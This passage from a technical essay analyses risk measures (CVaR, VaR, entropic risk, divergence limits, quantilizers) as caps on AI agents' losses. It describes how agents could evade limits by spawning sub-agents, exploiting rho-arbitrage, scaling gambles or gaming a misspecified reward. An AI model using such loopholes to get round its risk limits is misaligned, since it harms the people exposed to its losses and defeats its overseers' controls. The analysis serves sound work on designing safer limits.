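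A defender of subadditivity can reply that this extra harm belongs in the loss as a separate term. Suppose two copies always fail together, with probability 0.01. Each failure alone would cause a loss of 10, but together they cause a loss of 30, so the combination adds 10. CVaR at 5% is then 2 for each copy and 2 for the additional loss, which sum to the total CVaR of 6. Subadditivity holds, but limiting each copy's CVaR to 2 no longer keeps the total at or below 4. Whoever sets the limits also has to account for the additional loss, even though neither copy causes it alone.

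This makes additive budgets less convenient, but it is still better than relying on the entropic measure's surcharge. The size of that surcharge depends on θ, which may have nothing to do with how many databases the company can restore. Estimating the additional loss at least makes the designer consider how many the company can restore.

*Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?* (2008) raises a different objection by showing that when two institutions merge, the capital they are required to hold can fall so far that the risk of unpaid losses rises. For example, an agent that loses 100 with probability 0.05 has a CVaR of 100 at the 5% level, so a deposit of that size always covers its loss. Two such agents, if independent, have a combined CVaR of 105. If they share a deposit of 105, then 95 remains unpaid in the 0.25% of cases in which both fail, whereas separate deposits would cover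 both losses. A cap involves no deposit, but a regulator can make a similar mistake by using the lower combined figure to let a company run more agents.

### Comonotone additivity and distortion measures

Comonotone additivity rules out any discount for losses that rise and fall together. For two exact copies that always fail together, positive homogeneity already rules out a discount, because the total loss is twice one copy's loss. Comonotone additivity extends this to losses that are not proportional, such as those of a small and a large delivery robot that both do worse as a storm gets stronger. It also implies positive homogeneity, since any loss rises and falls with itself. The entropic measure is not positively homogeneous, so it can't satisfy comonotone additivity.

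The law-invariant risk measures with this property are the distortion risk measures. For a loss that is never negative, they have the form

ρ(L) = ∫₀^∞ g(P[L > x]) dx,

where g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. If g(p) = p, the integral is the expected loss. CVaR uses g(p) = min(p/α, 1), and VaR uses a function that is 0 up to α and 1 above it.

For the two independent agents in the table, the probability that the loss exceeds x is 7.84% when x is below 100, and 0.16% when x is between 100 and 200. CVaR at 5% changes these probabilities to 1 and 0.032, so the integral is 100 + 3.2 = 103.2. VaR changes them to 1 and 0, which gives 100.

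*Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026) notes that the measure is subadditive if g is concave, meaning that its slope never increases, and Weber adds that the measure is coherent only if g is concave. A concave g gives the rarest losses at least as much weight as their probability, whereas VaR gives them no weight.

Range value at risk is a compromise between VaR and CVaR. It might ignore the worst 1% of cases and average the next 5%, which may appeal to a tester who regards the most extreme simulated runs as outliers. It has the same flaw as VaR, since Weber proves that the insurers' trick works against it too. With 100 sub-agents, each could take the whole loss in its own 1% of scenarios, which the measure ignores.

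By contrast, the function g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is concave. Föllmer and Knispel note in their 2012 survey that it gives the expected largest loss among n independent copies. With n = 20, the agent that loses 100 with probability 0.04 has a risk of 55.8. This distortion measure is easy to estimate by running the agent in batches of 20 and averaging the largest loss from each batch.

### Copies that share their errors

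Any argument based on diversification is hard to apply to copies of one AI model, because they have the same weights and an input that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. If a fleet of delivery robots uses one vision model, a new kind of road sign could confuse all of them on the same morning. Tests on single copies measure how often each one fails, but not how often they fail together.

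Suppose a regulator caps the CVaR of a whole fleet at 200. The next table gives the 5% CVaR for a fleet of eight copies under different assumptions. In every row, each copy loses 100 with probability 0.04.

| How the eight copies fail | CVaR of the fleet |
|---|---|
| Independently | 182.8 |
| A shared fault stops all eight 1% of the time; other failures are independent | 288 |
| Always together | 640 |

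An assessor who assumes the copies fail independently would approve all eight. But the fleet's risk is far above the cap even if only a quarter of each copy's failures come from a shared fault, and more than three times the cap if the copies always fail together.

A regulator who adds up the separate risks doesn't need to know the correlation. Each copy has a CVaR of 80, so the cap allows two copies, with a total of 160. Subadditivity guarantees that the fleet's risk is at most 160 whatever the correlation, and comonotone additivity makes it exactly 160 if the copies always fail together. A coherent distortion measure such as CVaR is therefore the best choice for copies whose shared errors nobody has measured, provided the regulator adds up the separate risks and gives no discount for diversification. The drawback is that a company with independent agents can run only two instead of eight.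 It could earn a discount with evidence of independence, for instance from tests that give many copies the same unusual input.

VaR would be the worst choice here, because it assigns a risk of 0 to any number of these copies as long as they always fail together. The entropic measure penalises shared failures, but the separate limits then require the stricter test at nθ.

CVaR also fails to distinguish shared failures from independent ones when failures are very rare compared with the tail level α. For two copies that each lose 10 with probability 0.01, CVaR at 5% is 4 whether they fail independently or together. All the failures fit within the worst 5% of cases, and CVaR averages the losses over those cases, so one loss of 20 counts the same as two separate losses of 10. At the 1% level, CVaR is 10.1 if the copies fail independently and 20 if they fail together. A regulator who wants the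 measured risk of a small fleet to reflect shared failures should therefore choose an α no larger than the failure probability of a single copy.

### Star-shaped measures

A risk measure is star-shaped if ρ(λL) ≥ λρ(L) for every λ ≥ 1, so risk per unit of exposure never falls as the exposure grows. VaR and all convex measures with ρ(0) = 0 are star-shaped. Herdegen and Khan (2022), in *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures*, consider star-shapedness economically sounder than positive homogeneity, under which an acceptable gamble stays acceptable at any scale.

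If n exact copies always fail together, a star-shaped measure assigns them at least n times the risk of one copy, while a subadditive measure assigns them at most n times. Castagnoli and colleagues prove that a monotone and translation-invariant measure with both properties must be coherent. Someone who wants risk to grow more than proportionally with the size of a loss therefore has to give up subadditivity, but can keep star-shapedness.

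Measures that are star-shaped but not convex can arise when several experts assess the same risk. Castagnoli and colleagues show that the median of several convex measures is star-shaped but usually not convex. Suppose each of three reviewers worries about a different accident and calculates the loss as if that accident were certain. Agent A would lose 100 in the first reviewer's accident, and agent B would lose 100 in the second's. The reviewers' scores are 100, 0 and 0 for A, and 0, 100 and 0 for B, so both agents have a median of 0. Together the agents score 100, 100 and 0, and the median is 100. A panel that used the median would therefore approve each agent on its own, even though two of its three members would object to having both.

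Letting an applicant choose the most lenient reviewer also produces a star-shaped measure. Castagnoli and colleagues prove that every star-shaped measure is the minimum of some set of convex measures. Their financial example is a dealer who can choose which clearing house processes a trade, and so pays the lowest of several margin requirements.

Star-shapedness is a reasonable minimum requirement because it ensures that shrinking an acceptable risk never makes it unacceptable. But it can't replace subadditivity when each agent has a separate limit. VaR is star-shaped, and the agent with five sub-agents could still evade a VaR limit. A regulator who uses a measure that is star-shaped but not subadditive has to measure the agents' combined loss directly.

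### KL divergence across several agents

The KL divergence also adds up, but in a different sense. If two agents choose their actions independently under both the new policies P₁ and P₂ and the base policies Q₁ and Q₂, the probability of each pair of actions is a product. Its log-ratio is then a sum, and taking the average gives

KL(P₁ × P₂ ‖ Q₁ × Q₂) = KL(P₁ ‖ Q₁) + KL(P₂ ‖ Q₂).

A developer who limits each of n independent agents to k nats of divergence therefore limits their joint divergence to nk nats. The same rule applies to independent decisions that one agent makes in succession.

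This resembles subadditivity, but subadditivity concerns the risk of a sum of losses, and this formula contains no losses. In the running example, the joint divergence of two software agents is still higher if both always take the harmless action A than if each deletes a customer database once in a hundred runs. The joint divergence is also the same whether the agents work on separate databases or a single error in the world can ruin both agents' work.

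Coordination between the agents does change the joint divergence. Suppose each agent keeps the base policy's probabilities, but the two always choose the same action. Each agent's own divergence is 0, so separate KL limits would not detect the change, while the joint divergence is 0.67 nats. The chance that both delete a database in the same run rises from one in 100 million to one in 10,000. If the agents instead coordinate only their choices between A and B, and take the destructive action C independently as before, the joint divergence is still 0.67 nats, but the chance that both delete a database stays at one in 100 million.

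## Tail sensitivity: how a measure treats rare and very large losses

People often describe CVaR, unlike VaR, as sensitive to the tail, which can mean three things. A measure may depend on losses beyond a quantile, so that its value rises when the worst cases get worse. It may give worse losses more weight than milder ones. Or it may satisfy the axiom that Herdegen and colleagues call sensitivity to large losses, under which any position with some chance of loss becomes unacceptable when scaled up far enough.

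| Measure | Depends on losses beyond a quantile | Gives worse losses more weight | Sensitive to large losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Yes | No | No |
| VaR | No | No | No |
| CVaR | Yes | Only compared with losses outside the tail | Only for positions with no expected gain |
| Other spectral measures | Yes | Yes, by rank | Only for positions with no expected gain |
| Entropic | Yes | Yes, by size | Yes |
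| Expected utility | Yes | Yes, if strictly concave | If large losses outweigh equal gains by an ever larger factor |

A divergence from a base policy has none of these properties. A free-energy score without entropy behaves like the expected loss unless the preference prior gets steeper as losses grow.

### How much the worst losses count

In the running example, the software agent's base policy deletes a customer database once in 10,000 runs. If the loss from a deletion grows from a million to a billion, the policy's VaR at 5% stays at 1, while its CVaR rises from about 2,000 to about 2 million.

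But CVaR gives every loss in the worst 5% of cases the same weight. A 5% chance of losing 20 and a 1% chance of losing 100 both have a CVaR of 20. Herdegen and Khan criticise CVaR for not distinguishing between tails with the same mean.

Spectral risk measures can separate these two policies. They take a weighted average of VaR over all levels,

ρ(L) = ∫₀¹ φ(u) VaR_u(L) du,

where the weights φ(u) average 1 and never decrease as the losses get worse. These are the distortion measures with a concave g, and φ is the slope of g. For CVaR at 5%, φ is 20 in the worst 5% of cases and 0 elsewhere. The expected largest loss among 20 independent runs is another spectral measure, but its weight keeps rising towards the very worst cases. It is 12.8 for the 5% chance of losing 20 and 18.2 for the 1% chance of losing 100.

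A spectral measure weights a loss by its rank among the possible losses, whereas the entropic measure and expected utility weight it by its size. The difference is largest for very rare losses. Suppose a policy has a small chance of one large loss and otherwise loses nothing. The table gives the largest loss allowed when each measure is capped at 1.

| Chance of the loss | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 5% | Expected largest loss in 20 runs | Expected squared loss | Entropic, θ = 1 |
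|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No limit | 5 | 5.5 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 0.01% | No limit | 500 | 500 | 100 | 9.8 |
| 0.0001% | No limit | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 14.4 |

When a loss becomes 100 times rarer, the CVaR cap allows it to be 100 times larger. The other spectral measure does almost the same for rare losses, because its weight never exceeds 20. The entropic cap allows the loss to grow by only about 4.6 each time it becomes 100 times rarer, so it is close to a cap on the worst case. A designer who thinks that a loss 10,000 times as large is exactly 10,000 times as bad has no reason to prefer the entropic cap. But if nobody could recover from a loss of 50,000, the CVaR cap is too loose, even when the chance of that loss is one in a million.

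### A gamble of any size

These policies could only lose. If a policy can also gain, the gains may offset the losses in the risk calculation. Suppose an agent can save time by running an untested script on many jobs at once. With probability 0.99 the script works and the agent gains 2.5λ. Otherwise it fails and the agent loses 10λ, where λ is proportional to the number of jobs. The jobs all succeed or fail together because they share the script.

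The worst 5% of cases consist of the 1% in which the script fails and another 4% in which it works. CVaR is therefore (0.01 × 10λ − 0.04 × 2.5λ)/0.05, which is zero for every λ. The entropic risk with θ = 1 is ln(0.99 exp(−2.5λ) + 0.01 exp(10λ)), which becomes positive when λ exceeds about 0.42.

| λ | Gain if the script works | Loss if it fails | CVaR at 5% | Entropic, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
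| 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | −0.23 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 10 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 250 | 1,000 | 0 | 995.4 |

With a gain of 3λ instead of 2.5λ, CVaR would be −0.4λ, so the gamble would look safer as λ grew. Lowering α does not solve the problem. At α = 1%, the original gamble has a CVaR of 10λ, but a script with the same gain and loss that fails only 0.2% of the time again has a CVaR of zero.

Positive homogeneity limits how sensitive a measure can be to large losses. If ρ(L) is zero or less, then ρ(λL) = λρ(L) is also zero or less, so a position that is acceptable at one size is acceptable at every size. Herdegen and colleagues conclude that a positively homogeneous measure is sensitive to large losses only if it rejects every position with any chance of loss. If the measure is also translation invariant, it must equal the worst-case loss. If the risk of L were below its worst-case loss, we could subtract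 an amount m between the two. The remaining loss L − m could still be positive, but its risk, ρ(L) − m, would be negative, so the measure would accept a position with some chance of loss.

This result conflicts with the case for giving each agent a separate limit. Castagnoli and colleagues prove that a monotone, translation-invariant measure that is both subadditive and star-shaped is coherent. Such a measure can therefore be sensitive to large losses only if it is the worst-case measure. A regulator who wants a less extreme measure has to give up subadditivity, sensitivity to large losses, or another axiom.

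Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, would give up positive homogeneity. They argue that large institutions should be able to manage risk better, so a regulator can reasonably impose stricter limits on them. One of the original arguments for subadditivity was that firms might otherwise split into separate companies, and they think this argument has weakened since the 2008 crisis. The worry about splitting is stronger for AI agents, because creating another sub-agent is much easier than setting up another bank.

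### Leaving gains out of the risk

CVaR does satisfy the axiom for positions with no expected gain, because the average of the worst 5% of cases is higher than the overall average whenever the loss varies. If the script gained only 0.1λ when it worked, for example, its CVaR would be 1.92λ, and running it would be unacceptable at any size. Herdegen and Khan (2021), in *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*, note that, under a mild technical condition, every law-invariant coherent measure except the expected loss itself exceeds the expected loss whenever the loss varies. VaR does not satisfy the axiom even for positions with no expected gain, since it is −0.1λ for the script with the smaller gain.

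A designer can therefore avoid the problem by not counting gains when measuring risk. *Loss-Based Risk Measures* (2011) argues for this with the example of an exchange that sets margin requirements, the deposits that traders must make. The exchange is exposed to a trader's losses but not their gains, so only the losses should affect the deposit. Similarly, people whom an AI system might harm are often exposed to the losses it causes but don't share in the gains.

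If the designer replaces every gain with zero and then calculates CVaR, the original gamble has a risk of 2λ, and a cap of 1 limits λ to 0.5. This measure is still monotone, positively homogeneous and subadditive, but it is not translation invariant, because a guaranteed gain of 5 no longer lowers the risk by 5. Recording harms in the loss and benefits in a separate reward has the same effect. Neither method fixes VaR, which is still zero for a script that fails 1% of the time.

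### Measures that get stricter with size

Expected utility can also limit the size of the gamble. Herdegen and colleagues show that, for a utility function that is concave over gains, expected utility is sensitive to large losses exactly when the ratio of the harm from losing x to the benefit of gaining x grows without limit as x grows. Multiplying losses by a fixed factor is therefore not enough. If each unit lost counts as much as 20 units gained, the script has an expected benefit of 2.475λ and an expected harm of 2λ, so it is acceptable at any size. If a loss of x instead counts as x + x², the expected utility is 2.375λ − λ², which is negative once λ exceeds 2.375.

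A measure can satisfy the axiom but rule out a gamble only at an unreasonably large size. For example, a utility function that counts a gain of x as x^0.5 and a loss of x as x^0.8 satisfies the axiom, even though it is risk-seeking over losses, but it rules out the gamble only when λ exceeds about 44,500. A designer still has to calculate the size at which a chosen measure rules out a typical gamble.

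In the worst-case formula for convex risk measures, multiplying a loss by λ multiplies its expected value under every alternative model by λ but leaves the penalties on the models unchanged. Any finite penalty becomes negligible when λ is large enough. A measure is therefore sensitive if, for every possible event, it puts only a finite penalty on some models that make the event almost certain. The entropic measure meets this condition because such models have finite KL divergence. CVaR at 5% puts an infinite penalty on any model with a density ratio above 20, which excludes most of these models.

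Herdegen and Khan use this idea to modify CVaR. Their Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall is

LSES_b(L) = max over α of { CVaR_α(L) − b(1/α − 1) },

with b positive and α between 0 and 1. It allows every density ratio at a price of b for each unit by which the largest ratio exceeds 1. With b = 1, the script's risk is −2.375λ up to λ = 8 and 10λ − 99 above that, so the gamble becomes unacceptable when λ exceeds 9.9. A smaller b makes the measure stricter. For a continuous distribution, the result is a weighted average of CVaR and VaR at a level that depends on the loss, so it is about as easy to compute as CVaR.

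An alternative, loss value at risk, requires only a table of tolerated probabilities. A position is acceptable if, for every ℓ ≥ 0, its chance of losing more than ℓ is at most the tolerated probability α(ℓ). Herdegen and colleagues show that this measure is sensitive to large losses exactly when α(ℓ) approaches zero as ℓ grows. For example, if α(ℓ) = 0.05/(1 + ℓ), the script is acceptable only up to λ = 0.4. A regulator might find such a table easier to explain than a utility function. But the measure is not convex in general, so it does not reliably reward diversification.

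### ρ-arbitrage

In finance, an arbitrage is a position that costs nothing, may gain and cannot lose. A ρ-arbitrage also costs nothing and may gain, but it can lose even though its risk ρ is zero or less. If the agent can run the untested script for free, the gamble is a ρ-arbitrage for CVaR at 5%.

Armstrong and Brigo consider how such a position affects an agent with limited liability, which counts gains in full and treats every loss as zero. A trader who can lose no more than a job and a reputation has somewhat similar incentives. Armstrong and Brigo call a limit ineffective if, whatever its budget, the limited-liability agent can obey the limit and still raise its expected utility without bound. Assuming that the agent can buy any quantity at the same price per unit, they prove that a cap on a coherent risk measure is ineffective exactly when a ρ-arbitrage exists.

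The proof that a ρ-arbitrage defeats the cap is short. Let Y be the loss of a policy that meets the cap and X the loss of a ρ-arbitrage. By subadditivity and positive homogeneity,

ρ(Y + λX) ≤ ρ(Y) + λρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).

The agent can therefore add any amount of X without raising its risk, while its expected gains grow without limit. Lowering the cap does not help, because the argument works at any level. Armstrong and Brigo extend the result to some agents who dislike losses, as long as the benefit of gains grows faster than the harm from losses.

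Even an agent that bears all its losses may want a ρ-arbitrage. The script has an expected gain of 2.375λ, so an agent that maximises expected reward will make λ as large as it can. Every ρ-arbitrage for CVaR has a positive expected gain, because CVaR is never below the expected loss. Limited liability makes more difference under a VaR cap. A gamble might gain λ with probability 0.96 and lose 100λ with probability 0.04. Its VaR at 5% is −λ, although it loses 3.04λ on average. An agent that bears its losses and maximises expected reward would refuse this gamble, while one that ignores losses would take as much of it as possible.

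A limit on expected utility can restrain both kinds of agent. Armstrong and Brigo require an increasing, concave utility function for which the harm per unit of loss grows without bound as losses grow. In a market with finitely many assets at fixed prices, this limit is ineffective only if a true arbitrage exists. The expected utility of a ρ-arbitrage eventually falls without bound as the position is enlarged.

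Limiting the expected value of losses raised to any power above 1 is enough to bound λ, even if gains count for nothing. With a power of 1.1 and a limit of 1, λ can be at most about 6.6. Armstrong and Brigo's earlier paper, *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (2017), similarly finds that a constraint based on even a modestly concave utility function can restrain investors who seek tail risk. A cap on the entropic measure is also an expected-utility limit, since it is equivalent to a cap on E[exp(θL)].

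### How common ρ-arbitrage is

The gambles a market offers determine whether it contains a ρ-arbitrage. If returns are normally distributed, this depends on the highest available Sharpe ratio, which is the expected return above the interest rate divided by the standard deviation. Armstrong and Brigo find that a ρ-arbitrage for CVaR at α = 1% requires a ratio of at least 2.665, which they consider unrealistic for investments of a year or less. The threshold falls as α rises, to about 2.34 at 2.5% and 2.06 at 5%. Herdegen and Khan (2021) extend this kind of test to elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution and some with heavier tails.

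ρ-arbitrage is more likely in a complete market, where traders can buy or sell any payoff. A trader can create it by selling insurance against an event if the market price is high enough relative to the event's probability. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.1%, and insurance that pays 1,000 if it happens sells for 30, which is 30 times the expected payment. The seller's CVaR at 5% is 0.001 × 1,000/0.05 − 30, or −10, so a CVaR cap allows the seller to insure any amount. At a price of 10, the CVaR would be 10, and the cap would limit how much the seller could insure.

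Armstrong and Brigo prove that a complete market contains a ρ-arbitrage for CVaR at level α exactly when this ratio of price to expected payment is at least 1/α for some event. In the Black–Scholes model, a standard model of option prices, the ratio has no upper limit whenever the stock's expected return differs from the interest rate, so a ρ-arbitrage for CVaR exists at every level.

They also looked for a ρ-arbitrage in actual prices, using bid and ask prices from five days in February 2014 for exchange-traded S&P 500 index options that expired in March. They calculated the lowest level α at which some portfolio was a ρ-arbitrage for CVaR. Under a model fitted to past returns, the estimates ranged from below 0.01% to 0.39%. Two simulation runs for the same day sometimes gave very different values, such as below 0.01% and 0.19%. A second model, fitted to the option prices, gave a value below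 0.01% on every day. At the levels regulators normally use, a CVaR limit would therefore have been ineffective under either model.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Armstrong and Brigo assume that a trader can buy unlimited quantities at the quoted prices. They also stress that the result depends heavily on the probability model, and some apparent opportunities could come from a model that understates the chance of a crash.

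Risk limits usually apply whatever the market conditions, although a regulator could check each market for ρ-arbitrage before choosing a limit. Herdegen and Khan (2021) prove that for any positively homogeneous, translation-invariant measure less strict than the worst case, there is a market without true arbitrage in which some portfolios have ever higher expected returns and ever lower risk. Their later paper shows that a convex measure that is always finite and meets a continuity condition rules out ρ-arbitrage in every market without true arbitrage if and only if it is sensitive to large losses.

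### Whether AI agents can scale up

These theorems assume that an agent can enlarge a position without changing the position's odds or price per unit. A software agent can often do this by running the same script on more accounts or starting more copies of itself, but a delivery robot usually can't, since it can't carry a thousand times its normal load.

Repeating a gamble independently can be acceptable even when enlarging it is not. Suppose 1,000 agents each run a different script with λ = 0.4, and the scripts fail independently. Each script has an entropic risk of −0.094 at θ = 1, so their combined risk is −94, which is acceptable. This is reasonable, because on average about 10 scripts fail and lose 40 in total, while the others gain 990. If all the agents use the same script, the combined gamble has λ = 400 and an entropic risk of about 3,995. Sensitivity to large losses therefore limits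 how much can depend on a single failure, but not how many independent risks an agent takes.

Whether an AI agent bears its losses depends on its training objective. An agent that maximises expected reward bears them if the reward falls by the full amount of the damage. But if a run ends at the first serious failure with a fixed penalty of 10, greater damage does not reduce the reward further, so the agent has limited liability beyond that point. It would behave the same way if the reward left out harm to people other than the user.

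A cap on resources can stop the agent from enlarging a gamble without limit. If the agent has too little money or computing power to go beyond λ = 10, the script can lose at most 100. CVaR is still zero at that size, so only the resource cap limits the loss. The cap has to apply to all copies of the agent together, and it has to cover a resource that limits the damage. A cap on spending does little if one cheap command can delete a database of any size.

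Applying a risk limit repeatedly can have a similar effect. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, study a risk manager who continually estimates a trader's loss over the next short period, assuming the position stays the same. With normally distributed losses, a cap on CVaR limits the size of the position unless the asset's Sharpe ratio is above a threshold. For CVaR at 5% and an interest rate of zero, the threshold is an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.06 if the manager looks a year ahead and about 33 if the manager looks one trading day ahead. A strict enough limit of this kind reduces the expected utility that even a trader with limited liability can achieve.

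Armstrong and colleagues argue that the limit can fail again if the trader has access to derivatives, contracts whose payoff depends on the price of another asset. The trader can then pass every check while continually renewing contracts that usually pay a little and occasionally lose a lot. An AI agent that can write its own code or contracts may have similar freedom to choose the shape of its losses, but an agent that can decide only how often to take a fixed action does not.

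### Heavy-tailed losses

Giving more weight to large losses can make a risk measure infinite when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of losing more than x is x^(−a) for every x ≥ 1, so that a smaller a means a heavier tail.

| Measure | Requires | a = 0.8 | a = 1.5 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 5% | Nothing | 42.3 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
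| CVaR at 5% | A finite mean | Infinite | 22.1 | 4.1 |
| LSES, b = 1 | A finite mean | Infinite | 5 | 1.5 |
| Expected squared loss | A finite mean square | Infinite | Infinite | 3 |
| Entropic, any θ | A finite expected exponential | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

Under the entropic measure and EVaR, every policy with such losses has infinite risk, so a designer can't use either measure to choose the safest one. Expected utility is more flexible because the designer can choose how quickly the harm grows with the size of the loss. With a = 1.5, the expected value of the loss raised to the power 1.2 is 5, and a limit on this quantity is sensitive to large losses. LSES is also sensitive to large losses, and it requires no more than a finite mean. Loss value at risk can be finite even without a finite mean, if the tolerated probabilities fall slowly enough as losses grow.

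An infinite entropic risk is easy to miss, because an estimate from a finite number of runs is always finite. With θ = 1 and 10,000 runs, the estimate is at least the largest observed loss minus 9.2, and usually close to that bound when losses are heavy-tailed. The estimate therefore tends to keep rising as the designer adds runs.

Capping the recorded loss makes the entropic measure finite, but the cap then largely determines the result. For a = 1.5 and θ = 1, a cap of 1,000 gives a risk of about 990, and one of 10,000 gives about 9,986. A designer who knows the largest possible loss, such as the full value of a database, can use that as the cap. Otherwise, CVaR or LSES depends much less on an arbitrary choice, as long as the mean is finite.

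## What a limit on divergence from a trusted policy guarantees

If a base policy rarely causes harm, limiting a new policy's divergence from it puts an upper bound on the new policy's expected loss. The designer has to know how the base policy behaves, because the formula for divergence contains no losses and so divergence alone fails as a measure of risk. The size of the bound depends heavily on which divergence the designer limits.

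### From a limit to a risk measure

Let π₀ be the base policy and S the set of policies within the limit. Every policy π in S satisfies

E_π[L] ≤ max over π′ in S of E_π′[L].

The right side has the same form as the worst-case formula for coherent risk measures, with policies in place of models of the world. S is the same for every loss L, so the maximum is a coherent risk measure of the base policy's loss. *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence* (2020) proves this for the φ-divergences, which have the form E_π₀[φ(π/π₀)], where φ is a convex function and the density ratio π/π₀ is the factor by which π multiplies each action's probability. The paper also shows that the measure is law-invariant, meaning it depends only on how often the base policy causes each loss.

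A designer can therefore calculate the guarantee before training, from the base policy alone. The guarantee also covers harms that nobody has recorded. If the base policy's risk of leaking customer data is low by this measure, then every policy in S has a low expected loss from leaks, even if the reward ignores them. The guarantee assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it.

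### Four limits on one software agent

In the running example, actions A, B and C have losses of 0, 1 and 1,000,000, and the base policy takes them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3999 and 0.0001. Suppose the designer caps the density ratio at 10, so that no action can be more than ten times as likely as under the base policy. The worst policy within the cap takes C in 0.1% of runs and B in the rest, with an expected loss of 1,001. This is the base policy's CVaR at 10%. The same cap on models of the world would also give the CVaR at 10%. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) treats a cap of 1/q as a φ-divergence whose φ is infinite above 1/q.

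A KL limit of d nats gives entropic value at risk at level exp(−d), which is much looser. If the base policy takes an action with probability p, a policy that always takes it must diverge by at least ln(1/p) nats. For C, that minimum is ln(10,000), or 9.21 nats, so a limit of 10 nats permits an agent that deletes the customer database on every run. A limit of 1 nat still permits deletion in up to 15.5% of runs, and a limit of 0.1 nats in up to 2.3%.

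Keeping the expected loss near 1,001 would require a KL budget of about 0.0014 nats, which would let the agent raise the probability of the harmless action A from 60% to only about 62.6%. A density-ratio cap of 10 gives the same protection and lets the agent take A every time. Yet the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says KL is still the usual choice for training language models in 2026. It adds that many alternatives appeared in the literature and then were absent from the next version of the same model.

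The chi-squared divergence, χ² = E_π₀[(π/π₀ − 1)²], gives a bound that needs only the mean and standard deviation of the base policy's loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[L] − E_π₀[L] = E_π₀[(π/π₀ − 1)(L − E_π₀[L])] ≤ σ√χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation. The software agent's base policy has a mean loss of 100.4 and a standard deviation of about 9,999.5. With a chi-squared limit of 9, the bound is 100.4 + 3 × 9,999.5, or about 30,099.

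This resembles the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, a score that violates monotonicity. The two results are compatible because the bound is exact only when the probabilities needed to attain it are all nonnegative. With a chi-squared limit of 1, the formula again gives an expected loss of 8.95 for a 1% chance of gaining 100, but no policy can turn that gain into a loss, so the true worst case is 0. *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (De Bock, 2026) derives exact formulas for such worst cases when the number of outcomes is finite.

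*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that under any smooth φ-divergence, as the limit increases from zero, the worst-case expected loss at first rises in proportion to the standard deviation of the loss, σ. For a small KL limit of d, the rise is about σ√(2d). At 0.1 nats, this approximation gives the agent a worst-case expected loss of about 4,600, but the exact figure is about 22,600. A designer should not rely on the approximation when nearly all of the loss comes from one rare action.

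The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of actions. Under a limit of 0.1, the worst possible action can be 10 percentage points more likely than under the trusted policy, however rare it was there. The software agent could then take C in 10.01% of runs, with an expected loss of about 100,100. If losses have no upper bound, the limit does not bound the expected loss.

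An optimising system will use all the divergence that the limit allows. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a system maximises reward under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward. If the reward is wrong for those actions, even a perfect base policy does not help.

The next table compares the four limits. Each is the tightest that still admits every policy within a density ratio of 10.

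| Limit | Highest probability of C | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio of 10 | 0.1% | 1,001 |
| Chi-squared divergence of 9 | 3.0% | 30,099 |
| KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats | 31.8% | about 317,900 |
| Total variation distance of 0.9 | 90.0% | 900,100 |

Calculating these figures requires the base policy's probabilities, which a designer may have to estimate by running it. *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (Li, 2026) shows that the number of runs needed also depends on the choice of divergence. If φ grows faster than linearly, as it does for KL and chi-squared, a designer can set a sufficient number of runs without knowing the base policy. If it does not, as with total variation, the number needed can be arbitrarily large, because the worst case may depend on an action that almost never appears. The survey *Distributionally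 Robust Optimization* (2024) also divides divergences by growth rate. When φ grows at most linearly, policies can move a fixed share of their probability towards ever more extreme outcomes while staying within the limit.

Even for a density-ratio cap, estimating the risk can take many runs. In 1,000 runs of the software agent, there is a 90% chance that C never appears, and the estimated CVaR at 10% would then be 1 instead of 1,001.

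These bounds all apply to the new policy's expected loss, and its tail risk can be higher. If the agent takes C in 0.1% of runs and B otherwise, the new policy's CVaR at 5% is about 20,001. A density-ratio cap limits this CVaR, because the new policy's CVaR at level α is at most the base policy's CVaR at level αq. Here αq is 0.5%, and the bound is again 20,001. A regulator who cares about the worst 5% of the new policy's runs should therefore check the worst 0.5% of the base policy's runs.

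### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a decision rule based on the density-ratio cap. It ranks the base policy's actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q of their total probability, keeping their relative probabilities. Suppose the software agent's reward wrongly ranks C above B and B above A. With q = 0.1, the top 10% is C's 0.01% plus 9.99% from B, so the agent takes C in 0.1% of runs. If the reward correctly ranks A first, the agent always takes A.

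*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of this work, says that a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost of at most ten times the base policy's, and that no strategy with the same protection does better. It also responds to the worry that an agent aiming only for a good enough result might reach it by building a second agent that maximises. A quantilizer would rarely do this if the base policy rarely does.

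Language model developers often use a similar method called best-of-n, in which the model writes n responses and a reward model picks the best one. This can't make any response more than n times as likely, so best-of-10 also keeps the software agent's expected loss below 1,001.

The guarantee depends on what the recorded reward leaves out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides the true reward into the recorded reward and a hidden part, and assumes the hidden part averages at least −k under the base policy. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer loses at most k/q from it. But if it can be positive, hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the average. Suppose A has a hidden gain of 1,000 and C a hidden loss of 6,000,000. These cancel exactly in the base policy's average, but the agent that takes C in 0.1% of runs and B otherwise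 has an expected hidden loss of 6,000.

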